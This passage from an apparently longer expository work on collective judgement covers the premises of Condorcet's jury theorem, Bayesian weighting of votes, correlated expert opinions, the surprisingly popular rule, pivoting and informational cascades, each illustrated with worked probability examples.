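Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, shows that a natural defence of the theorem is flawed because it defends competence over cases in general but independence within one particular case. The defence is that judges are competent because they are right in most cases, and that their votes are independent, once we take the evidence and other circumstances of a case as given, because they don't look at one another's ballots.

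Dietrich and Spiekermann's book chapter on jury theorems compares the premises under three ways of understanding the probabilities:

| Facts held fixed | Are votes independent? | Does competence exceed one half? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No, because common causes vary | Plausibly, over a broad range of questions |
| The state | No, for the same reason | Plausibly, in both states |
| The state and all common causes | Plausibly, if no vote influences another | Not when the circumstances are misleading |

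In the last row, all common causes are fixed, so only private causes still vary, such as how well each juror slept or whether a juror was listening to a particular witness. One juror's private causes don't affect the other jurors, so independence is plausible. But if an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera's recording, an attentive juror will almost certainly convict, and a juror who acquits may simply have missed the recording.

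Dietrich objects that nobody can normally know that competence exceeds one half in a particular case. An observer who sees that the evidence strongly suggests guilt can predict that most jurors will vote "guilty". Their competence is then close to 1 if the defendant is guilty and close to 0 if the defendant is innocent. To find out which, the observer would have to settle the question the jury is there to answer.

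Holding so much fixed may also leave almost nothing to chance. Perfectly rational jurors with the same starting beliefs and no private evidence would all vote the same way in a given case. Their votes would be trivially independent, and adding more jurors would not change the result.

Competence is easier to defend if no facts are fixed. Dietrich argues that people are right more often than wrong over any natural range of questions, such as all criminal trials, and that anyone who noticed they were usually wrong could improve by reversing every judgement. The second argument requires people to learn how often they are wrong, so it doesn't apply to a juror who never finds out whether past verdicts were correct.

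Average competence above one half does not guarantee that larger groups do better, even if votes are independent given all common causes. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which half of the questions are easy, with competence 0.99, and half are difficult, with competence 0.49. One person is right with probability 0.74. The majority in a group of 101 is right with probability 0.71, which falls to 0.63 in a group of 1,001 and 0.51 in a group of 10,001. Adding members barely helps on the easy questions, which one person almost always gets right, and makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the difficult ones.

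### Competent more often than not

Dietrich and Spiekermann resolve the tension by keeping the common causes fixed and weakening the premise about competence. They assume a *tendency to competence*, meaning that for any ε, competence is at least as likely to be ½ + ε as ½ − ε. For example, competence of 0.8 must be at least as likely as competence of 0.2. As in Condorcet's theorem, all voters have the same competence on a given question.

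Under these premises, the probability of a correct majority never falls as an odd-numbered group grows, and it approaches

$$P(\text{competence} > \tfrac{1}{2}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{competence} = \tfrac{1}{2})$$

The limit is the probability that the facts point to the right answer, plus half the probability that they are neutral, because on neutral questions the majority of even a very large group is right only half the time. If voters had competence 0.8 on four questions in six, 0.5 on one and 0.2 on one, the limit would be 4/6 + 1/12, or 0.75.

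The proof that larger groups do better pairs opposite levels of competence. At competence 0.2, a majority is wrong exactly as often as it would be right at competence 0.8. Enlarging the group therefore improves accuracy on a question at 0.8 by as much as it reduces accuracy on a question at 0.2. With five questions at 0.8 for every one at 0.2, the gains outweigh the losses. In the example with competence 0.99 and 0.49, there are no questions at 0.51 to offset those at 0.49, so the premise fails.

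The premise is quite strict. If competence on the sixth question in the example is 0.3 instead of 0.2, people are more competent, but the premise no longer holds, because competence is never 0.7. The majority in a group of 21 is then right with probability 0.837, slightly above the limit of 0.833, so enlarging the group further must at some point reduce its accuracy, though only by a tiny amount here. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that the distributions modellers normally use contain both members of each pair, which avoids this problem.

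Dietrich and Spiekermann also argue that education and deliberation can raise the limit, whereas in Condorcet's theory a large enough crowd succeeds even if its members are barely competent. How much they raise it depends on which questions people get better at answering. If training raised competence on the misleading questions from 0.2 to 0.45, average competence would rise from 0.70 to 0.74, but the limit would stay at 0.833. A further rise to 0.55 would bring the limit to 1.

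Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem does not cover people who copy one another, because if one vote directly influences another, the two can remain dependent even when every common cause is held fixed. The theorem applies to isolated economists with the same data, but not to economists who announce their forecasts in turn and follow each other.

### Interchangeable voters

Ladha had reached a related result in 1993 without naming any common causes. The result assumes that voters are interchangeable, meaning that the probability of a particular pattern of right and wrong votes depends only on how many voters are right, not on which ones. Bruno de Finetti proved that an unlimited supply of such voters behaves as if chance first picked a number α between 0 and 1, and each voter were then right independently with probability α. In a very large crowd, α is the share of correct votes. In the example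 of the six questions, α is 0.8 with probability 5/6 and 0.2 with probability 1/6.

According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, Ladha concluded that a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter if α always exceeds one half, has a symmetric, single-peaked distribution with a mean above one half, or has a beta distribution with a mean above one half. Berg's urn, with its Beta(7,3) distribution, meets the last condition. Dietrich and Spiekermann replace all three conditions with the requirement that α tends to exceed one half, and prove that the majority's reliability then grows with group size towards the same kind of limit as before. They also correct Ladha's conclusion by noting that under two of the original conditions the majority may only be as reliable as a single voter, since α could always be 1.

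Interchangeability is easiest to justify as a description of what an observer knows. Dietrich reads Ladha's probabilities this way. An official who knows nothing that distinguishes one voter from another should treat them as interchangeable, even if some are much more competent than others. The limit is then the confidence the official should have in a huge majority. It doesn't identify whether evidence, training or heat causes the shared errors, so it doesn't show how to reduce them.

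### Unlimited fresh evidence

In a book chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann dismiss the infallibility of huge groups as "an artifact of unjustified premises". Their dismissal is hardest to defend when every new member brings new evidence. For example, doctors can keep taking samples from a patient, and chemists can keep repeating an experiment. If the results are independent given the state, Condorcet's conclusion follows.

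The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems describes this as perhaps the only possible case of infallibility, but expresses doubt that the tests would be independent, since something about the patient's physiology might make them all unreliable. Suppose the test is right with probability 0.8 in five patients out of six, and with probability 0.2 in the sixth, whose blood contains a substance that interferes with it. Every doctor takes a new sample and average accuracy is still 0.7, but no number of doctors can raise the majority's reliability above 0.833, because repeating the test removes only the errors that vary from sample to sample.

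Infallibility is still possible when there are common causes, as long as no shared circumstance ever reduces accuracy to one half or less. A well-understood measurement may come close to meeting this condition. If an interfering substance makes the test give the wrong result in only one patient in a thousand, the limit is 0.999, which is enough for many purposes. The doctors could raise the limit by using tests that work in different ways, so that one substance could not make them all wrong.

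Courts and governments can rarely produce evidence in this way. A crime leaves a limited number of traces, and an economist cannot rerun the months before a recession. For such questions, Dietrich and Spiekermann's criticism is justified. Mathematical questions are different, because logic fully determines whether a conjecture is true and an ideal reasoner would never have to guess. But real mathematicians can share a misleading intuition, and adding more of them to a vote would then make the wrong answer more likely to win.

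## How an ideal Bayesian would weigh the judgements

A majority vote gives an expert and a beginner equal weight, and it treats two people who relied on the same source as if they had separate sources. An ideal Bayesian who knew how every judgement arose would correct for both problems. These corrections can make a group much more reliable, but they require knowledge that whoever counts the votes may not have.

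### Unequal competence

Suppose that voters judge independently given the state, that each is equally competent in both states, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. A vote from someone with competence *p* then multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by *p*/(1 − *p*), just as a test result does. If competence varies from voter to voter, the odds of infection after all the votes are

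$$\prod_{i \text{ votes infected}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;\times \prod_{i \text{ votes healthy}} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Logarithms turn these products into sums. Give each voter the weight

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The odds exceed 1 exactly when the votes for "infected" have more total weight than the votes for "healthy", so the best rule is a weighted majority. It picks the more probable answer after every possible pattern of votes, so no other rule is right more often. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) proved this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984) worked out many of its consequences in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*. If the starting odds are uneven, their logarithm is also added to the total weight for "infected".

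With natural logarithms, a vote has a weight of 0.41 if the voter's competence is 0.6, 0.85 if it is 0.7 and 2.20 if it is 0.9. The weight is zero at a competence of 0.5 and negative below that, because a vote from someone who is usually wrong is evidence for the other answer.

In a panel with one expert of competence 0.9 and four members of competence 0.6, the four have a combined weight of 1.62, which is less than the expert's 2.20. The Bayesian therefore always follows the expert and is right with probability 0.90. A simple majority is right with probability only 0.786, because three or four of the weaker members can outvote the expert. The weaker members' votes still change the Bayesian's confidence. If all four disagree with the expert, the probability that the expert is right falls from 0.90 to 0.64, and if all four agree, it rises to 0.98. With six such members, the Bayesian would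 overrule the expert if all six disagreed with the expert.

Weaker members can also improve the verdict itself. In Shapley and Grofman's example, two experts have competence 0.9 and three other people have competence 0.6. One expert alone is right with probability 0.900, a simple majority with probability 0.877 and the weighted majority with probability 0.927. The weighted rule follows the two experts when they agree and the majority of the other three when the experts disagree. Many sets of weights produce this rule, so the aggregator needs only a rough idea of each person's competence.

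Each person's weight depends only on that person's competence, but their influence on the group's decision also depends on the competences of the others. In a group with competences 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best member's weight exceeds the other two weights combined, so the best rule is to follow that member alone. If the weakest member improves to 0.65, the best rule becomes a simple majority.

When competence differs between the two states, a vote's weight also depends on which answer it supports. The test described earlier catches 80 percent of infections but clears only 60 percent of healthy patients. A positive result multiplies the odds of infection by 0.8/0.4, or 2, and a negative result divides them by 3. If five doctors use this test and vote three to two for infection, the odds of infection are 8/9, so the patient is slightly more likely to be healthy. Requiring four positive results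 out of five, instead of three, raises the panel's reliability from 0.812 to 0.825.

### What a bare vote leaves out

A person's competence is an average over easy and hard cases, and the person often knows which kind they are facing. Suppose each doctor's test gives a clear result half of the time and a blurred result otherwise. A clear result is right with probability 0.9 and a blurred one with probability 0.5. Each doctor's competence is still 0.7, and a majority of three is still right with probability 0.784.

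If the doctors also report whether their results were clear, the Bayesian can ignore the blurred ones:

- With one clear result, or with two, the panel is right with probability 0.9. (If two clear results conflict, the panel has to guess.)
- With three clear results, it is right with probability 0.972.
- With none, it is right with probability 0.5.

Averaged over these cases, the panel's reliability is 0.859. Using only the doctors' votes would lower it by more than seven percentage points, mostly because two guesses can outvote one clear result. To avoid this loss, the doctors must know how good their evidence is and report it honestly, and the aggregator must be able to compare one doctor's confidence with another's.

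### Judges with a common source

When votes depend on one another, the Bayesian can no longer give each vote a separate weight and add up the weights. The general method is to compare how probable the whole pattern of votes would be in each of the two states.

In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which, and the other two are each right with probability 0.9. A unanimous verdict must then be wrong. Following the majority is right with probability 0.81, and reversing unanimous verdicts raises this to 0.82. No set of weights can produce this rule, because a third vote for an answer shows that it is wrong.

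Dependence more often comes from shared sources. Suppose five doctors call a patient infected because they all read the same positive test, and two others each read a separate test that was negative. The vote is five to two for infection, but two of the only three tests are negative, so the patient is healthy with probability 0.7. For such cases Shapley and Grofman recommend dividing voters into blocs that are independent of one another, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then weighting each bloc's verdict as if it came from one voter.

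When the overlap is only partial, the Bayesian has to remove the shared part. If two people report odds that rest partly on the same evidence, and the rest of their evidence is independent given the state, then

$$\text{pooled odds} = \frac{\text{first person's odds} \times \text{second person's odds}}{\text{odds from what they share}}$$

This is the correction Lena needed earlier. Karim's odds were 7/3, hers were 1, and the test they had both seen gave odds of 7/3 alone. Dividing the product of their odds by the odds from the shared test gives the correct pooled odds of 1, a probability of 0.5. But Lena could calculate this only because she knew which test they had in common. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies the same problem for an aggregator who consults several experts with shared information.

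With full knowledge of the dependence, a Bayesian can sometimes succeed where a majority fails. Take the earlier leader model with a very large crowd, competence 0.7 and a copying rate of 0.3. The percentage voting "infected" would be:

| | Leader right | Leader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patient infected | 79 | 49 |
| Patient healthy | 21 | 51 |

The majority is right only when the leader is right. A Bayesian who knows the copying rate and the competence can tell all four cases apart, and so is always right, even without knowing what the leader thinks. If 49 percent vote "infected", the Bayesian concludes that the patient is infected, although the majority voted "healthy".

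Nitzan and Paroush's *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1984) shows that, if people's skills stay the same, the best rule for independent votes is at least as reliable as any rule for votes that people changed after hearing one another's views. This is because an aggregator who has the original views could always imitate the influence before counting, for example by replacing one person's vote with another's. The theorem does not cover discussion that makes people more skilled, or groups that cannot use the best rule. For example, a group with competences 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 that has to use a simple majority is right with probability 0.792 when its members vote independently, and 0.9 when the weaker two copy the expert.

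### The effective number of judgements

For numerical estimates, a simple formula expresses the cost of dependence. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how many independent sources would be as informative as a given set of dependent ones. Suppose *n* people estimate a quantity with equal accuracy, and the errors of every two of them have correlation *r*. As with correlated votes, their average has an error variance of σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*, where σ² is the variance of one person's error. The average of *m* independent estimates would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judgements:

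$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

At a correlation of *r* = 0.1, 100 judgements are worth about nine independent ones. Adding more can never raise that to more than ten, because the formula approaches 1/*r* as the number of judgements grows. The 101st person adds less than 0.01 of an independent judgement. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, call it surprising that one more correlated expert usually adds so little.

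Real correlations can be much higher. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, cites studies that found correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. If errors were correlated at 0.82, even an unlimited number of economists would be only as informative as 1.2 independent ones. Such figures need care, however, because the formula requires the correlation between errors. The forecasts of two excellent forecasters are highly correlated because both follow the same events, whether or not their remaining errors coincide.

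The best composition of a group also depends on its size. According to *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, the most accurate type of forecaster should be in the majority in small groups, while the type whose members are least alike should be in the majority in large ones. Suppose one type has an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between its members' errors, and another has a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.1. The average of three forecasts has a lower error variance if they come from the first type (0.67 against 0.80), but the average of five has a lower error variance if they come from the second (0.56 against 0.60).

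For yes-or-no votes, the effective number is only a rough guide, because correlation alone does not determine how reliable the majority is. In the leader model, a copying rate of 0.3 gives a correlation of 0.09. The formula then equates a very large crowd with about 11 independent voters, whose majority would be right with probability 0.92, but the crowd's majority is right with probability only 0.70. At a copying rate of 0.2, the formula equates the crowd with 25 independent voters, whose majority would be wrong nearly 2 percent of the time, but the crowd's majority is almost never wrong.

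### Does one more follower count?

Philosophers have asked a similar question about laypeople who hear that many experts agree. If one expert has already endorsed a claim, does the agreement of someone who follows that expert add anything? In 2001 Alvin Goldman proposed a test based on Bayes' rule. It compares the chance that the follower would agree if the expert's claim were true with the chance that the follower would agree if it were false:

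$$\frac{P(\text{follower agrees} \mid \text{expert asserts the claim, claim true})}{P(\text{follower agrees} \mid \text{expert asserts the claim, claim false})}$$

A disciple who accepts whatever a guru teaches is certain to agree with the guru whether the teaching is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so agreement from any number of such disciples leaves the odds unchanged. Nitzan and Paroush's best rule likewise gives no weight to people who only copy.

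Most followers copy only some of the time. Suppose a doctor copies a senior colleague half of the time and otherwise relies on a private test, and that the colleague and the test are each right with probability 0.7. The doctor agrees with probability 0.85 if the colleague is right and 0.65 if the colleague is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1.31. After the colleague diagnoses an infection, the probability of infection is 0.70. The doctor's agreement raises it to 0.75, whereas an independent doctor's agreement would raise it to 0.84.

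Disagreement from the same follower should count in full. The follower can disagree only after using the private test, so a contrary vote reveals the result of that test. It brings the probability back to 0.5, just as an independent doctor's disagreement would. An aggregator who gave followers a lower weight whether they agreed or disagreed would underweight their dissent.

Three replies to Goldman raise the question of how often agreement adds no evidence. David Coady (2006) pointed out that someone who defers completely to an expert may still have chosen that expert well. If two specialists disagree, and a patient who can pick the better one 60 percent of the time follows one of them, this choice multiplies the odds in that specialist's favour by 1.5. But the evidence comes from the choice, so it would be a mistake to count it again for every later claim the patient accepts.

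Jennifer Lackey (2013) argued that people who rely on others often remain alert to signs that something is wrong, and so still contribute a judgement of their own. Even weak checks can add up. If followers accept 95 percent of an expert's true claims and 80 percent of the false ones, one follower's agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.19. Agreement among 20 followers multiplies them by about 31, provided their checks are independent given whether the claim is true. If all 20 look for the same warning sign, their agreement is little more evidence than one follower's.

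Zach Barnett (2019) focused on whether one could have predicted the agreement. If it was certain that two people, or twenty, would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief provides only as much evidence as one person's. This fits Goldman's test, because agreement that is certain in advance is certain whether or not the claim is true. But unpredictable agreement can also fail to add evidence. Someone who decides by tossing a coin agrees with the expert half of the time whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is again 1.

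Coady's and Lackey's examples are consistent with using Goldman's ratio to measure how strongly agreement counts as evidence. The examples show that the ratio is probably above 1 for many real followers, and that a layperson will seldom know by how much.

### Surprisingly popular answers

An aggregator often does not know who relied on what, but the voters may have some idea of what others know. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this knowledge in the "surprisingly popular" rule. For a yes-or-no question, it works as follows:

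1. Everyone answers the question.
2. Everyone also predicts what percentage of the others will answer "yes".
3. The aggregator compares the actual percentage with the average prediction.
4. If "yes" is more common than people predicted, the group's answer is "yes". If it is less common, the answer is "no".

Prelec and colleagues asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, presumably because they knew it is a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who knew this expected most others to get it wrong, while those who answered "yes" expected nearly everybody to agree with them. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore higher than its actual share. This made "no" more popular than predicted, so "no" was the rule's answer.

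To see why this should work, suppose 60 percent of people would answer "yes" if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90 percent if it were. People know these two figures but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, so their predictions lie between 60 and 90 percent. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual share is 60 percent, below the average prediction. The same reasoning holds whenever an answer would be more popular if it were true than if it were false.

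Asking for confidence is no substitute. Prelec and colleagues prove that votes and confidence alone cannot always identify the correct answer, even with an unlimited number of ideal Bayesian respondents. They give numerical models of two questions, the other being whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer "yes" | 0.67 | 0.67 |
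| Confidence of those who answer "yes" | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Confidence of those who answer "no" | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Average predicted share of "yes" | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions distinguish the two questions. They show what respondents assumed before considering their own evidence. Without the predictions, an aggregator would count those assumptions once for every respondent.

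In tests on 490 questions, the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions for which respondents also gave their confidence, it made 35.8 percent fewer errors than the majority and 24.2 percent fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2 percent fewer than a rule that picks the answer with the higher average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

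The surprisingly popular rule reduced errors by 48 percent on state capitals but only 14 percent on general knowledge. The capital questions always asked about a state's most populous city, which makes the Philadelphia mistake unusually common, so the larger reduction may not carry over to ordinary questions. When art professionals judged whether a work would sell for more than $30,000, the majority was too cautious because everyone knew that expensive works are rare. For a $100,000 work, an average professional was right 30 percent of the time and the majority only 10 percent. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50 percent to about 25 percent.

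The aggregator needs no information about competence or correlation, but respondents must have a fairly good idea of how others would vote in each case. If they have none and predict an even split, the rule follows the majority. Systematic errors in prediction are a bigger problem. If 95 percent of people answer an easy question correctly but the average prediction was that 97 percent would, the rule picks the wrong answer. Respondents can also manipulate the result by giving a low prediction for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding honest answers with a scoring system called the Bayesian truth serum.

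The rule also cannot correct evidence that misleads everybody. In the earlier example of six questions, people read the shared evidence correctly 80 percent of the time, and the evidence is misleading on one question in six. If people know these figures but not which way the evidence points, 80 percent vote for the answer it favours, while the average prediction for that answer is 61 percent. The rule therefore chooses that answer whether or not it is true, so its reliability stays at 0.833.

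*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the rule from single answers to rankings. Ten items have more than three million possible rankings, too many for respondents to predict how often each will occur, so they predict only the most popular item or a single ranking.

### Separating shared from private information

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) develops a similar method for numerical estimates, called pivoting. People give their own estimate and predict the average of the others' estimates.

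Suppose a biased coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. Everyone in a large crowd has seen the same ten tosses, five of them heads, and each person has also seen ten private tosses. Having no other evidence, each person averages the two results. The private tosses average 70 percent heads across the crowd, so the mean estimate is 60 percent. Adding people does not correct this underestimate, because everyone includes the same ten unrepresentative tosses.

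To predict what others will estimate, each person combines the shared tosses with a guess about the private tosses of others, for which the best available figure is the person's own estimate. The average prediction is therefore halfway between 50 and 60 percent, or 55 percent. It lies closer to the shared information than the mean estimate does, so the gap between the two shows in which direction the private information points. The simplest version, minimal pivoting, moves the mean by the size of this gap:

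$$\text{corrected estimate} = 2 \times \text{mean estimate} - \text{mean prediction}$$

Here it gives 65 percent, which removes half of the error. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes moving twice as far, which gives the correct 70 percent in this example. The ideal distance depends on how many people have private information and how much it contributes to their estimates, which the aggregator usually doesn't know. Rilling proves that in large crowds of the kind this model describes, doubling the correction is never worse on average than using the plain mean, but any larger multiple could be worse.

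Rilling compared these methods on data from 12 experiments with coins, calorie counts, grocery prices, basketball games and general knowledge. The doubled correction was more accurate than the mean in all 12 experiments and was the best of the seven methods in eight of them. It reduced the typical error for grocery prices by 12 percent, compared with 7 percent for minimal pivoting. An even larger correction would have been best in nine experiments.

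With pivoting, as with the surprisingly popular rule, the aggregator needs to know less, but the respondents must be able to tell roughly what others know. Pivoting can offset misleading shared evidence only if some people also have private evidence. In a supplement to their paper, Palley and Soll report that minimal pivoting worked best for coins close to fair and less well for heavily biased ones.

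### When a plain majority is safer

A Bayesian with the wrong information can do worse than someone who just counts votes. In the earlier panel of one expert and four members of competence 0.6, an aggregator who believes the expert's competence is 0.9 will always follow the expert. This beats a simple majority if the expert's true competence is above 0.726. If it is actually 0.6, the expert is right with probability 0.60 and the majority with probability 0.68.

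Small errors in estimating people's competence often don't change the decision. With three doctors of competence 0.7, an aggregator can overestimate one doctor's competence by as much as 0.14 and still always side with the majority. If the estimate exceeds 0.845, that doctor's opinion decides every case, and the panel's reliability falls from 0.784 to 0.70. So when people are similarly competent, precise weights help little, and a large error in the weights can make the panel no more reliable than one of its members.

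Bradley and Thompson (2011), in *A (mainly epistemic) case for multiple-vote majority rule*, found much larger benefits from weighting in simulations where average competence was 0.51. Among 15 people, a simple majority was right with probability 0.54 and a weighted majority with probability 0.99. But competence in this group ranged from 0.14 to 0.88. The weighted rule gained by reversing the votes of the least competent members, and few real committees have members who are known to be wrong 86 percent of the time.

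Bradley and Thompson doubt that anyone normally knows enough to compare different people's competence so precisely. They propose instead to give each person as many votes as there are questions and let people put several votes on the questions they understand best. People then only need to compare their own abilities across subjects. Groups of 15 were right with probability 0.90 or 0.97, depending on how members distributed their votes. But the method can do worse than a simple majority if people misjudge their own strengths.

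Misjudging how much people's judgements depend on one another sometimes affects only confidence in the conclusion. Someone who treats 100 equally good estimates with correlation 0.1 as independent will still average them correctly, but will expect the average's typical error to be less than a third of its actual size. Likewise, a Bayesian who wrongly assumes that equally competent voters are independent will still side with the majority, but too confidently.

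Trying to correct for dependence can be riskier than ignoring it. The Bayesian who could always recover the truth from the leader's crowd had to distinguish a vote of 49 percent from one of 51 percent. Suppose the copying rate is 0.28, not 0.3. When the leader is wrong, 50.4 percent of a very large crowd now vote correctly, so the majority is always right. But the Bayesian still assumes a rate of 0.3, and so expects the correct answer to get 49 percent when the leader is wrong and the wrong answer to get 51 percent. Because 50.4 is closer to 51, the Bayesian rejects the correct answer every time the leader errs, and is right only 70 percent of the time.

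Knowing the leader's opinion would prevent this. If the leader thinks the patient is healthy, the Bayesian expects 21 percent of the crowd to vote "infected" if the leader is right and 49 percent if the leader is wrong. A result of 50.4 percent clearly indicates that the leader is wrong. In this case, finding out what the leader thinks is much more useful than estimating the copying rate more precisely.

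## Herding: how choosing in sequence loses information

A well-informed Bayesian could recover the truth from the opinion leader's crowd because many followers still voted according to their own tests. When people choose one after another and see what earlier people chose, everyone after the first two can end up ignoring their own test, even if they all reason perfectly. Two papers showed this independently in 1992. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) has the simpler model.

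### Four doctors in turn

Suppose Ines, Jonas, Karim and Lena diagnose a patient in that order. Each has one private test with accuracy 0.7 and hears the earlier diagnoses, but not the test results behind them. Each wants to give the right diagnosis and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced. The patient is again equally likely to be infected or healthy. If Ines's test is positive, the following happens:

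- Ines has no other evidence, so she says "infected". The others can infer her test result with certainty.
- Jonas also says "infected" if his test is positive. If it is negative, the two tests cancel and he tosses a coin.
- Suppose Jonas says "infected". Karim knows that Ines's test was positive, but Jonas may have tossed a coin. Jonas's agreement therefore counts for no more than that of the earlier follower who copied a colleague half of the time, and it raises the probability of infection only from 0.70 to 0.753. A negative test of Karim's own would lower this to 0.567, which still favours infection. Karim therefore says "infected" whatever his test shows.
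- As before, Lena learns nothing about Karim's test from his diagnosis. She has the same evidence from others as he had, so she also says "infected" regardless of her own test, and so does everyone after her.

If Jonas had disagreed with Ines, Karim could have inferred that their tests cancelled out. Karim would then have been in Ines's original position, and Lena in Jonas's.

Karim, Lena and their successors are in an information cascade, because it is rational for them to ignore their own signals. They also form a herd, because they all choose alike from some point on. But a herd can form without a cascade. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes herds in which every member would have dissented if given a contrary enough signal, but nobody received one. Choices in such a herd still reveal a little about people's signals, though sometimes too little for the group ever to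 correct a mistake. If signals can be arbitrarily strong, wrong herds eventually break. A cascade can also occur without a herd. When customers crowd a restaurant, a long run of them may persuade the next person to eat elsewhere, whatever that person has heard about the food. To identify a cascade, an observer therefore has to know both what people did and what they would have done with different signals.

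### How reliable a herd becomes

The first two doctors are both right with probability *p*(*p* + 1)/2, which is 0.595 at competence 0.7. They are both wrong with probability 0.195. With the remaining probability, *p*(1 − *p*) or 0.21, they disagree and the process starts again with the next two. The chance that ten doctors get through without starting a cascade is only 0.0004. In the long run,

$$P(\text{correct cascade}) = \frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

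At competence 0.7 this is 0.753. An endless line of doctors is therefore only about five percentage points more reliable than one doctor.

The result depends on what people do in a tie. Suppose Jonas always follows his own test when it conflicts with Ines's diagnosis, and later doctors do the same. Two matching diagnoses at the start then prove that two tests agree, and the formula becomes

$$P(\text{correct cascade}) = \frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

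This gives 0.845. Blum, Diana and colleagues (2024) give an equivalent result in *Pessimism Traps and Algorithmic Interventions*, where they use the model to study communities in which people pass up opportunities because others like them did. Under this rule, an average of 3.4 people choose before a cascade begins, compared with 2.5 under the coin rule, so the herd's choice is based on slightly more evidence.

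Both rules can be compared with a vote in which nobody hears the others:

| Group size | Separate votes | In sequence, own test in a tie | In sequence, coin in a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.819 | 0.751 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.834 | 0.753 |
| 21 | 0.974 | 0.845 | 0.753 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.845 | 0.753 |

Under the coin rule, the majority of an endless herd is less reliable than a majority of three people who vote separately. If people follow their own tests in a tie, the herd is more reliable than three separate voters but less reliable than seven. A little algebra shows that both comparisons with three voters hold at every competence between 0.5 and 1. A Bayesian who saw every test would do as well as a majority of the same number of separate voters, and so would almost certainly be right in a large group.

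A doctor far down the line still benefits from listening, because her own accuracy is 0.753 or 0.845 rather than the 0.70 she would achieve alone. *Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies (2016)* makes a similar comparison for signals that are right two times in three. If everyone sees all earlier choices and follows their own signal in a tie, a wrong cascade occurs with probability one fifth. If nobody sees any earlier choices, a third of the people are wrong. Individuals are right more often when they see earlier choices, but a count of their votes can correct the errors only when they don't.

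### Ties without coins and signals without owners

The figure can be about as low without anyone tossing a coin. Banerjee (1992), *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B, where A starts with a 51 percent chance of being better. Ninety-nine people have signals in favour of B, but the only person with a signal for A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first's, so A's slight initial advantage, which settles every tie, sends the second person to A. That choice reveals nothing, because the second person would have chosen A with either signal, and everyone else follows. If each signal is right with probability 0.7, the long-run chance that people herd to the better restaurant is 0.756, almost the same as under the coin rule.

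Banerjee's main model differs more from the doctors' case. People choose from a continuous range of options, only one of which pays anything. Each person receives a signal with probability α, and the signal points to the right option with probability β and otherwise to a random one. Two false signals never coincide, so if two people's signals match, both are right. But someone without a signal copies an earlier choice, and later people cannot tell whether two people chose the same option because their signals matched or because one copied the other. They still choose the same option as the second person, unless their own signals point to an option that somebody has already chosen.

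However large the group, the probability that nobody ever chooses the right option is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}{1-\alpha(1-\beta)}$$

If half of the people receive signals and 70 percent of signals are right, the probability that nobody finds the right option when they choose in sequence is 0.18. If they chose separately, somebody in a large group would almost certainly find it.

In this model the herd starts with people who have no evidence, whereas all the doctors have some. The herd also depends on near misses being worthless. Banerjee contrasts this with a case where people estimate an unknown average and want to get as close as possible. Each person adjusts the estimate slightly to reflect a private signal, so later people can work out the signal, and the estimates converge on the truth. A yes-or-no diagnosis cannot show such small adjustments.

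### Who bears the cost

Each doctor in a cascade gives the diagnosis that is most likely to be right, but later doctors learn nothing from it. Banerjee calls this the "herd externality". An externality is an effect of a decision on people other than the person making it.

Suppose the doctors follow their own tests in a tie, and everyone knows that Karim will report his own test even when the first two agree. His accuracy falls from 0.784 to 0.70, but the herd's long-run reliability rises from 0.845 to 0.875. In a long line, a gain of three percentage points for everyone else easily outweighs Karim's loss. But if he cares only about being right himself, he has no reason to report his own test when the first two agree on the opposite result.

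Banerjee shows that people who do not yet know their place in the line could agree to prevent the first few from seeing one another's choices. If the first 21 doctors diagnosed separately, later doctors could follow a majority that is right with probability 0.974. Instead of fixing the number in advance, doctors could report their own test results until one answer leads by a set margin. The probability that the leading answer is right then depends only on the size of the lead, as in the earlier formula for pooling. A lead of two again gives 0.845, while a lead of six gives 0.994 and takes about 15 doctors on average.

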